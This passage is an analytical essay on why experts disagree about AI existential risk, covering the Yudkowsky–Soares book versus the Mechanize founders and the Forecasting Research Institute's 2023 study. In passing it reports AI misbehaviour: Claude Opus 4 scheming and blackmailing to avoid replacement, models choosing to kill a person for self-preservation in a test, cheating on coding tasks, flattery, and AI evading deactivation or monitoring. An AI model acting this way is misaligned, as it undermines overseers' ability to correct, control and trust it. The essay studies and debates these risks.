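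Alexander considers whether AI can improve itself recursively a crux, and he was surprised that "AI as Normal Technology" barely mentions it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it isn't a crux for them, since better technical design can't overcome obstacles that lie outside the system. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved, so it is at least partly a crux for them too.

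The *AI 2027* team has not named an observation that would make them give up their view, but they have published dates and moved them when the evidence changed. They treat some benchmarks of research engineering as important evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research, so slow progress on those benchmarks should push their dates back further. A reader of the joint article asked what evidence from the next two or three years would move each side most. In the article, the two sides had already said they were working together on measures that could distinguish the two futures early. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their project for evaluating AI agents into an early warning system for abilities that could transform whole fields.

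The two accounts could be tested if an AI company handed nearly all its research to AI while the rest of the economy had changed little. If *AI 2027* is right, progress should then speed up sharply, and the resulting systems should be able to learn unfamiliar jobs without years of practice in real workplaces. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the systems should keep failing in ways that only wide use reveals, and progress should slow until the company has learned from customers. A shortage of computing power could also slow progress, so the company would have to publish enough detail to distinguish the two causes.

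A clear result would settle much of the argument about dates, but it would not show whether people can safely control a system whose goals they have failed to align. Whichever side was wrong about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor could still think that monitoring and restricted access would be enough, and Kokotajlo could still expect those controls to fail, even as late as 2050.

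## Yudkowsky and Soares against the founders of Mechanize

Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagree about how capable AI will become in the next decade, so it is hard to tell how much they would still disagree about the danger if they shared a forecast. In a dispute from late 2025, the two sides agree on much of the forecast. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill every human being. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the company Mechanize to automate all human work, find the book's arguments meritless. If both sides expect AI to take over most work, different forecasts of capability can't explain why only one side expects extinction.

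Barnett has put the chance of doom this century at less than 20% if there is no global pause, and estimated that several people at MIRI put it above 80%. This gap is smaller than the hundredfold differences elsewhere in the debate, but it is still at least sixteenfold when measured in odds, since 80% is 4 to 1 in favor and 20% is 4 to 1 against.

### A shared forecast of full automation

In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger thezvi quotes Mechanize's launch announcement, in which the company promises training data and simulated workplaces that will "enable the full automation of the economy". The simulations are meant to cover whatever people do at their jobs, including long tasks with no clear measure of success. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that a machine can in principle do any task, and that businesses will eventually automate nearly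 all human jobs because a worker with better tools is still a bottleneck. For example, a person has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, so one person can't clean a thousand rooms at once the way a thousand robots can.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) describe the resulting economy, in which trillions of digital workers and robots raise output at least tenfold, wages collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive, and people live well on investments and welfare payments. Both essays end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, so some of this is advertising, though a company that only wanted to please the public would be unlikely to advertise a collapse in wages. In August, Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize. Google had completed the deal by September and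 Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider.

The two sides agree more about where AI is going than about how fast it will get there. The founders expect most of the value to come from ordinary jobs rather than from "geniuses in a data center", and Erdil has argued that scarce compute would restrain an intelligence explosion. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI who has defended the book against another critic, says that its central argument doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff. He also separates the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, which the book calls an easy call, from the question of whether anyone will build it soon, which the book doesn't call easy.

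The two sides disagree completely about whether anyone can stop superintelligence. Barnett and his co-founders compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, which people can delay but not divert. According to Harms, MIRI's greatest hope is a global ban that gives alignment research time to catch up. The founders have more at stake in the safety question than most optimists do, because if they are right that superintelligence is unavoidable and Yudkowsky and Soares are right about its effects, nothing anyone does will save us.

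### From training to extinction

The book's argument starts with how developers make these systems. They train a language model by gradient descent instead of writing goals into it. Gradient descent makes many small changes to the billions of numbers inside a neural network, each in the direction that improves the network's score. The score depends on what the system does, and researchers can't yet tell from the numbers why it does it.

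Training can reward different motives equally. For example, a chatbot might answer kindly because it cares about the person or because it has learned to play a kind character. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K.'s point-by-point defence of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, summarises the book as concluding that an AI's real goals correlate, at best, with what training reinforced, and not with what the developers were trying to instil. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproducing and produced people who love ice cream.

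While an AI system is weak, the difference between its goals and the ones its developers intended may hardly show. A much more capable system has many more ways to achieve its goals, and the best of them may not include humans. Whatever its goals, it would also have reason to gather resources and prevent interference. In the book's account, the AI wins because it is so much more capable, and people die as a side effect. Engineers therefore have to solve the problem while AI is still too weak to resist them, and the solution has to keep working once AI is strong enough to resist, because they won't get a second chance.

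The orthogonality thesis supports only part of this, because it allows a superintelligence to have goals that are fatal to us but doesn't establish how likely training is to produce them. Instrumental convergence explains why the system would seek power, but only if it pursues its goals persistently over long periods. Whether training produces such systems is also an empirical question.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely partly on a counting argument. In a passage on role-playing, they say that most goals that could make an AI enjoy acting friendly would turn out badly if the AI pursued them hard. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, segyges objects that this kind of reasoning would also seem to rule out algorithms that plainly work, such as phone autocorrect. There are far too many possible words to check at every keystroke, but autocorrect works without checking them all.

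The number of possible goals doesn't determine how likely training is to produce a safe one. Suppose there are a million possible goals and only ten are safe. If training picks one at random, the chance of a safe goal is 1 in 100,000. If training on human writing makes each safe goal 100,000 times as likely as each unsafe one, the chance is about 50%. The orthogonality thesis is equally true in both cases. The chances differ because of how strongly training favours some goals over others, which we can learn only from facts about training.

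### What present models show

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers hardly any such facts. Its main chapter on misaligned goals has a dialogue of roughly 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but effectively no empirical research. The nearest thing to evidence is an online appendix listing six kinds of bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to "alien drives". Claude Opus 4 schemed and resorted to blackmail, and several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic invented. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. Grok called itself MechaHitler, an update made ChatGPT absurdly flattering, and chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide.

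Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do all of this too. Hitler was a person, and people flatter, cheat and blackmail one another. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares apparently would, should also accept AI systems that are morally similar to humans.

S.K. offers a counterexample: GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, which it urged users to post about on Reddit, is hard to attribute to any ordinary human drive. He also asks how reassuring human drives would be, given that Germans who had them supported the Nazis. The second objection is more damaging. If a system blackmails an engineer to avoid being replaced, it matters little to the engineer whether a human might have done the same, because the problem is that nobody intended the behavior.

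The rarity of serious misbehavior is also less reassuring in the future Barnett and colleagues expect. If one digital worker in a million misbehaved badly, an economy with a trillion of them would contain a million that did. Copies of the same model might also go wrong in the same circumstances, which people seldom do.

### Evolution and gradient descent

Barnett and colleagues think the comparison between AI training and evolution fails because evolution can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. In their view, this is closer to the way a brain learns, and the effects of upbringing are fairly predictable. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

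Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, made a large part of this argument in early 2023, after Yudkowsky had argued on a podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope explained that people love ice cream because evolution gave them reward circuits that respond to sugar and fat. Eating ice cream activates those circuits, which makes people want more. He concluded that AI developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, though he admitted that this is hard when they don't fully understand their own reward functions. He also pointed out that our ancestors could not come to value genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas an AI that has read human writing will have a concept of human values.

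Pope expected more from present methods than Yudkowsky did. Like Byrnes, Pope is a counterexample to the idea that the more people expect from scaling, the more they fear AI.

Critics of the Mechanize essay reply that developers can have access to every connection in a network without controlling which values it acquires. Developers choose a scoring rule and an update rule, both simple enough to fit in a genome, and many different sets of values could fit the same training data. That reply weakens the contrast with evolution, but it isn't enough to support the book's conclusion, because the training data still contain far more information about human values than a genome does.

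In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training strengthens the ones they prefer. Harms says that if slaveholders had used this method, their AI would have learned to argue for slavery. His example is closer to the Mechanize view than he may have intended, because the AI that defends slavery, like the child who disapproves of lending, has absorbed the values around it. Harms objects that those values may be wrong, and that a model under pressure to please will tell people what they want to hear. Better data about training could show whether models absorb our values, but not whether those values are good enough to hand to something far more powerful.

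### One try or many

Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that engineers get only one try. Cars and planes became safer because people built them, watched them fail and improved them. They say OpenAI's models became more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through the same kind of patching, rather than because anyone solved alignment. They argue that AI systems will spend a long time somewhere between powerless and unstoppable, like Microsoft today, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world.

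Engineering matters here because a slower takeoff leaves more time for repairs. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this in their book by comparing AIs to enslaved dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows anything about dragons. The point doesn't depend on the analogy, though, because extra time helps only if weaker systems show the faults that stronger ones will have. S.K. notes that current models can probably detect when someone is testing them. Harms thinks that no existing AI is aligned and that most look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm.

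Harms was replying to a review by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose numbers are useful because he expects people to survive superintelligence even though he thinks they will probably build it.

| What has to happen for a catastrophe | His probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| Humanity builds AI that could seize power | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align it | 30% |
| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% |
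| Nobody shuts it down after a near miss | 40% |
| It is able to defeat humanity | 80% |
| All five | 2.6% |

Harms thinks that multiplying stages like this tends to make estimates too low, because people choose middling probabilities for each stage, forget other routes to the same disaster, and don't revise their later estimates enough after imagining that the earlier safeguards have failed. (Bentham's Bulldog gives misuse of AI a separate 8%.) But the method can also make estimates too high. Harms himself shows that giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years implies a 63% chance of doom.

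Suppose a pessimist keeps the 90% for building such AI and also puts 90% on each of the other four steps. The result is 59%, about 23 times the first person's estimate. If both people became certain that humanity would build it, their estimates would rise to 2.9% and 66%, but the ratio would stay the same because it comes entirely from their different expectations about training, repair and the human response.

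### Which argument the essay answers

Barnett and colleagues say that the AI safety community has no standard argument, so they answer its central figure. Some readers objected that this made their task too easy. An older version of the argument, found in Bostrom's work, doesn't depend on AIs having alien minds. It holds that a superintelligence could be disastrous if it pursued anything short of what people collectively want. Harms recommends Christiano's account of how humans might lose control without a sudden attack. A reply to a book may reasonably address only that book, but refuting it doesn't refute these other arguments.

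*Life after work*, the founders' forecast, compares future humans to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6% of the workforce and live well on the labour of migrants. But Qatari citizens control their state. The comparison assumes that humans will still control theirs when AI does nearly all the work, which is the point in dispute.

*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a forum response to the essay, finds a rough common thread among the pessimists and excuses their differences because the field is young. Their disagreement still makes the response's author wary of assigning high probabilities to doom, which seems sensible because each of their arguments is incomplete.

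### Predictions that could fail

In their essay, the founders of Mechanize mainly criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's method, saying that the two only ever explain results afterwards. They ask for a theory of training that makes testable predictions about systems that precede superintelligence, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees with this demand.

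One defence of the pessimists is that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. Pessimists made plenty of predictions that distinguished them from people who thought general AI was impossible or would remain a mere tool. Neither they nor the optimists who also expected capable, independent agents made many predictions that distinguished the two groups. Others answer that the relation isn't symmetrical. If one theory implies a green sky, another implies a sky that isn't green, and a third allows either, observation could refute the first or second but not the third.

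Barnett and colleagues have the stronger case on this point, though by less than they think. Their view implies that repeated testing and repair should keep making models more controllable, so a long run of failures would count against it. Improvement wouldn't count against Yudkowsky's view, because he has allowed that companies may well patch problems such as AI-induced psychosis and merely hide the strangeness. A claim that is hard to test before the event can still be true, but high confidence in it needs explaining. Harms attributes his own confidence to years of looking for solutions and finding none. He thinks a newcomer who became equally pessimistic from reading one short book would be making a mistake.

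The two sides also disagree about how much a model's good behaviour proves. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness reveals little, because companies trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office. The comparison relies on long experience with coworkers, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence.

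In a hypothetical example, the initial estimate is a 50% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and a model with safe goals fails a safety test 1% of the time.

| How often a model with dangerous goals fails | Chance of dangerous goals after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 83% |
| 50% | 34% | 98% |

Yudkowsky and Soares are alarmed by bad behaviour but find little reassurance in good behaviour. Someone who accepts the first row can consistently hold this view, but only if safe models seldom fail. Barnett and colleagues think a basically decent model that learned from people would sometimes misbehave as people do. If safe models also failed 5% of the time, a failure would not be evidence that a model is unsafe.

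Experiments could narrow this disagreement. For example, researchers could deliberately train models to have hidden goals and measure how often tests expose them. The results would apply directly only to models about as capable as the ones tested. Applying them to a system that far surpasses its testers requires extrapolation, and disagreement over how far to trust that extrapolation could plausibly come from philosophical premises.

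### What a repair would show

Suppose a company tests a new model before release, finds that it doesn't reliably stay within the limits its users set, and delays it to fix the problem. Each side could fit this into its own account.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument gives reason to expect this kind of failure. After developers had spent years training models to obey, a successor to one of the world's most capable models still did not reliably respect limits. Barnett and colleagues can point out that overstepping instructions is an ordinary fault also seen in earlier systems, that OpenAI found it before release, and that holding a product back to fix it is how iteration is supposed to work.

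The outcome of the repair would be more informative than the failure. If the founders of Mechanize are right, the company should be able to fix the fault, and the fix should hold in later and stronger models, including in situations the tests didn't cover. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the fix may well succeed in the tests while the underlying goals stay wrong, so the fault should return in a new form once a model has more freedom or can better tell when it is being watched. A few generations of models could show which pattern is more common, if companies publish their failures as well as their fixes.

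## The 2023 study that brought sceptics and concerned experts together

People who argue about AI risk in public seldom say how much a particular piece of evidence would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, paid 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about the risk to work this out over eight weeks of reading, arguing and forecasting. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the risk more than a hundred times higher than the typical sceptic did. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

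### The tournament that came first

The study grew out of FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with FRI, reports that 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. FRI rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so differences in short-term forecasts already looked like a poor explanation of the gap.

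Critics offered a simpler explanation. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. For the follow-up, FRI chose fewer people and gave them one topic. The sceptics came from the tournament, where each had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and explained the forecast well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned group, FRI wanted AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists who would probably put the risk above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

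The sceptics prepared by reading Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, tried to summarise that person's view, and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

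The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below a million, for at least a million years.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
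| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to about 170. Much of that change had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three gave political reasons, such as the attention AI had started getting from governments and the public after GPT-4 came out. One of these three went from 60% to 30%.

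Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. One of the five started at one in 100 million, then estimated an even chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upward, and realised that it must already be too low. The sceptic multiplied it by ten, and later by ten again, admitting there was very little logic behind the second increase.

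### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the gap: the groups had not understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things after 2030, or they had different views of the world that went well beyond AI.

At the end, the researchers tested whether the two groups had misunderstood each other by asking everyone for the best arguments on both sides. The answers matched well. Both groups said the sceptics relied on the difficulty of killing everybody, the number of things that would have to go wrong, and the lack of real examples. Both said the concerned group relied on fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and commercial pressure to be careless. The sceptics even gave an argument for worry that the concerned group seldom used, that a sufficiently terrible outcome deserves caution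 even if it is unlikely.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement in their summary, and strong evidence in their conclusion. Moderate seems right, because a person can recite an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. But the sceptics spent more than twice as long on the project as their opponents, with extra reading and tuition from experts, and their median estimate of the risk rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Another eighty hours seems unlikely to have changed it much more.

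Participants in other projects of this kind often fail to agree too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. About 34% said the work had changed someone's beliefs, and 24% said it had not. Most of the others said it was complicated.

### Scoring a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Nearly all were about whether an event would happen by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. FRI then calculated how high they ought to put the risk if it did not.

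Someone might put the chance of existential catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a crux coming true at 20%. If the crux came true, their forecast would drop to 6.2%, and if it didn't, the forecast would rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two results must average 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%), because anyone who expects to revise a forecast up or down on average should have revised it already.

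The average change is therefore always zero, so FRI measures the size of the change regardless of direction. It calls the result the value of information. If p is the forecast before the answer and q the forecast after it, the size of the change is

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For this example:

Crux comes true: D ≈ 0.123

Crux doesn't come true: D ≈ 0.006

Value of information: 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.006 ≈ 0.029

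Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.562 on the same scale, so this crux is about 5% as informative as knowing the outcome. (FRI uses a different base for the logarithm, which doesn't affect the percentage.) A low percentage doesn't mean that a person's mind is closed, since this crux would cut the person's forecast by three quarters if it came true. For at least half of the concerned participants, the best question in the study scored about 5% or more, and for at least half of the sceptics the best question scored 9.5% or more.

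FRI's other measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer an answer would bring two people on average. The best shared crux was whether METR, then known as ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside a controlled setting. The median pair, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael (both aliases), gave the following forecasts.

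| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crux comes true | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if it comes true | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

FRI combines the two chances into a single estimate of 22% and expects the gap to narrow from 22.7 to 21.48 points, or by about 5%. A weighted average of the figures in the table gives 21.7, but FRI measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which probably explains why its figure is lower. If evaluators found the three abilities, the gap in percentage points would widen, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which they do not find them and Yael becomes slightly less worried.

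The 5% figure mainly shows that Blake and Yael did not expect very different things from the next seven years. It is weaker evidence of how either would respond if something surprising happened. Neither can expect their own forecast to move on average, so the expected gap between their forecasts, in percentage points, can shrink only if they disagree about how likely the crux is. If Blake had also given the crux a 31.5% chance, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points, however shocking the discovery might be.

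### The questions that mattered and the ones that didn't

The next table gives each group's median forecasts for some of the questions, with the sceptics' figure first. Before any of the questions were answered, the median forecast for catastrophe was 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned experts.

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
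| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 1% / 25% | 1% / 25% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% / 20% | 0.1% / 6% |
| Experts accept a solution to alignment in principle | 5% / 5% | 0.1% / 2% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war lasting a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.2% / 40% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1% / 28% |
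| The compute needed for top performance in a field falls 100-fold in a month | 2% / 15% | 0.3% / 32% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 70% / 65% | 0.12% / 25% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 20% |
| US economic growth averages 4% a year | 10% / 25% | 0.1% / 25% |

The concerned group would learn most from alignment researchers changing their minds, followed by a war between major powers and the evaluators' findings. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming worried, followed by a forecast by top superforecasters that a technology capable of wiping out humanity would almost certainly exist by 2100, and then an AI swinging an election on its own initiative. Apart from each group's interest in its own peers, the lists of top questions had nothing in common, and evidence that reassured one side would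 often leave the other's view unchanged.

Several often-debated milestones turned out to matter very little. Six questions had no value to the median person in either group, including whether AI would write published review articles and bestselling apps, whether American growth would speed up, and whether the government would require testing before release. Questions about reliable coding and famous mathematical problems were only slightly more useful. On both, the sceptics expected more of AI than the concerned group did, whereas under the simplest form of the engineering explanation, people who expect more from AI should also fear it more.

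The question about compute is much closer to the argument over a software intelligence explosion. Participants in both groups tended to think that a hundredfold gain in efficiency within a month would mean that AI had learned to improve itself, and FRI identified this as its second shared crux. If it happened, the median sceptic would triple their risk estimate to 0.3%, while the median concerned participant would put the risk at 32%. Settling one of the field's most technical disputes in the pessimists' favour would therefore still leave the two medians about a hundredfold apart.

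### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a much longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a world in which the median person rates their life below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens because of AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
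| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

These are medians of separate answers, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%. Over the whole period, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one such outcome and the concerned group gave 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this substantial evidence that the two sides disagree more about when AI will go badly than about whether it will.

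That is partly true, but the groups had different disasters in mind. The sceptics' median forecasts for each outcome before 2100 add up to about 7.6%, including 6.5 points for widespread misery, such as life under a global surveillance state, and less than 0.1 points for extinction. The concerned group's medians add up to 23.5%, including 15.5 points for extinction. Some of the agreement comes from counting widespread misery and extinction as the same kind of event.

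From the forecasts and discussions, FRI identified four long-range questions that seem to drive the groups apart:

- how long it will take AI to far surpass humans in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Only the question of timing is an engineering question in the narrow sense. The others are empirical, but measuring chips or algorithms won't answer them. On goals, one sceptic argued, much as the founders of Mechanize do, that systems trained on human data will pick up human values. Others pointed out that deception and violence have drawbacks, so an AI might often do better without them. The concerned group answered that a system can behave well throughout training and badly in situations it has never met, and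 that even a limited goal can give an AI reason to gather resources.

### What the forecast of powerful AI leaves out

One pair of numbers looks fatal to the engineering explanation. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. If an existential catastrophe requires powerful AI, the final forecasts split like this:

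Sceptics: 0.90 × 0.13% ≈ 0.12%

Concerned: 0.88 × 22.7% ≈ 20%

The two groups' forecasts of whether powerful AI will arrive explain none of the gap. The sceptics are slightly more confident that it will, so the groups' forecasts of the risk if it does arrive must differ by a little more than their overall forecasts. This calculation combines medians from separate questions, but no reasonable adjustment for that would change the result.

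But an AI can meet this definition and still fall far short of the one that the concerned group fears. FRI also asked when AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said never. If sceptics think AI will surpass most professionals this century but take several more centuries to leave humanity far behind, they do disagree with the concerned group about capabilities, specifically those beyond what the definition of powerful AI requires.

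Some of the sceptics' explanations were engineering claims. In follow-up calls and written comments, they said that AI would lack physical skills long after it had mastered mental ones, that some important tasks would still need people, and that useful training data might run out. Two of them would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory data as humans do. Other explanations were not engineering claims. The sceptics gave a median 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Whether that happens depends on costs and political decisions as well as on what machines can do.

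FRI did not ask for the probability that AI will far surpass humans in every area by 2100, which would distinguish between these possibilities. The table shows how much depends on that probability, assuming the concerned group would say 80% and using three possible answers for the sceptics. All the figures in the first column are invented.

| Sceptics' chance of far-superhuman AI by 2100 | Their implied risk if it arrives | Share of the gap due to capability (log scale) |
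|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24% | 9% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 54% |
| 1% | 12% | 86% |

The concerned group's implied risk is 25% in every row. The engineering explanation accounts for almost none of the disagreement under the first answer and most of it under the last. All of these answers are compatible with a 90% chance of powerful AI.

The date of 2450 is about power, which depends partly on human decisions, so it favours a low number less than it seems to. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked whether the question covered people taking the advice of trustworthy AI, gradually turning themselves into machines, or deliberately choosing AI successors. Someone could expect brilliant machines by 2060 and still give a much later date, or none, because they expect humans to stay in charge.

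A question about economic growth is closer to a proper test, since a boom would require AI to be both capable and widely used. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. If such growth happened, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe would be 26% and the sceptics' would be 0.5%. The sceptics' estimate would be five times what it was before, but still less than a fiftieth of the concerned group's. Ten participants thought such growth would be a bad sign, four thought it would make no difference, and eight thought it would be a good sign, partly because it would suggest that people had learned to control very capable AI.

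### Slow change and extinct mammals

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that arguments about AI repeatedly became arguments about how to make predictions in general. The sceptics tended to start by observing that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from the arrival of humans, who drove large mammals to extinction on most continents, and expected a more intelligent newcomer to be bad for us too. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that something would end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, whereas the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent.

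The two groups also disagreed about long theoretical arguments. Many sceptics reasoned that extinction requires a series of steps, each of which might not happen. One said college discussions had taught him to distrust thought experiments. A concerned participant called Teshi reasoned that survival also requires a series of things to go right, and called the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure". With four independent steps at 50% each, the sceptics' style gives a 6% chance of extinction and Teshi's gives 94%. Better estimates of each step would help, but someone would still have to decide whether extinction or survival is the outcome that needs explaining.

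FRI found further evidence that the two groups had different worldviews when it looked at whom they trusted. The median sceptic would not change their forecast at all if alignment researchers became much less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that people who disagreed only about facts would take more notice of one another. They may be right, but a disagreement about facts can also cause distrust. A sceptic who thinks alignment researchers have misjudged AI for years has a reason to ignore their next opinion, whatever either side thinks about theory in general.

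This part of the study best supports the premises explanation, but it is also the least rigorous. FRI measured how informative each crux was but did not do the same for worldviews, and it says that a detailed analysis was beyond the scope of the project. The passages on worldview rest on the organisers' interpretation of what people wrote and said. At least one premise was also open to correction. A concerned participant kept the comparison with earlier species but cut a forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* in wiping out other human species was less bleak than expected.

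### How far to trust the numbers

With eleven people in each group, a few unusual participants can change a median. FRI checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven at random from the original participants and ranking the questions again. The concerned group's interest in alignment researchers held up well, and the sceptics' top question ranked above each of the others in about three quarters of the draws, but much of the order below that was noise.

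The way FRI recruited participants is a bigger problem for anyone trying to identify the causes of the disagreement. It chose people because they held opposing views, and it found most of them in two communities with different training, friends and habits. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually resolve within a year or two, where assuming that little will change often works well. Safety researchers chose a field that exists because of a theoretical argument. The study can't show whether participants' ways of reasoning produced their views on AI or both came from something else, and it provides little information about the many people whose estimates lie between 1% and 10%.

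The strict definition of catastrophe also inflated the ratio between the groups' estimates. An AI that killed 99% of humanity would not count if the survivors recovered. When FRI asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the sceptics' median estimate was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. This narrows the final gap by about a third on a log scale, but the remaining 32-fold difference suggests that the groups disagreed about much more than whether a few people would survive.

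The conditional forecasts deserve the most caution, because participants spent only about ten minutes on most of them. One question described two AI disasters, the second much larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that this would raise the risk from 25% to 37%. When FRI asked again and allowed about an hour, the median was 17%, below the original 25%.

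Participants also misjudged what would change their forecasts. The concerned participants often said that new policies would make little difference, but three of them later lowered their forecasts because politicians had started to pay attention. Events may therefore change more minds by 2030 than the scores suggest, especially if several surprises happen together, since FRI only asked about them one at a time.

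### What has happened since

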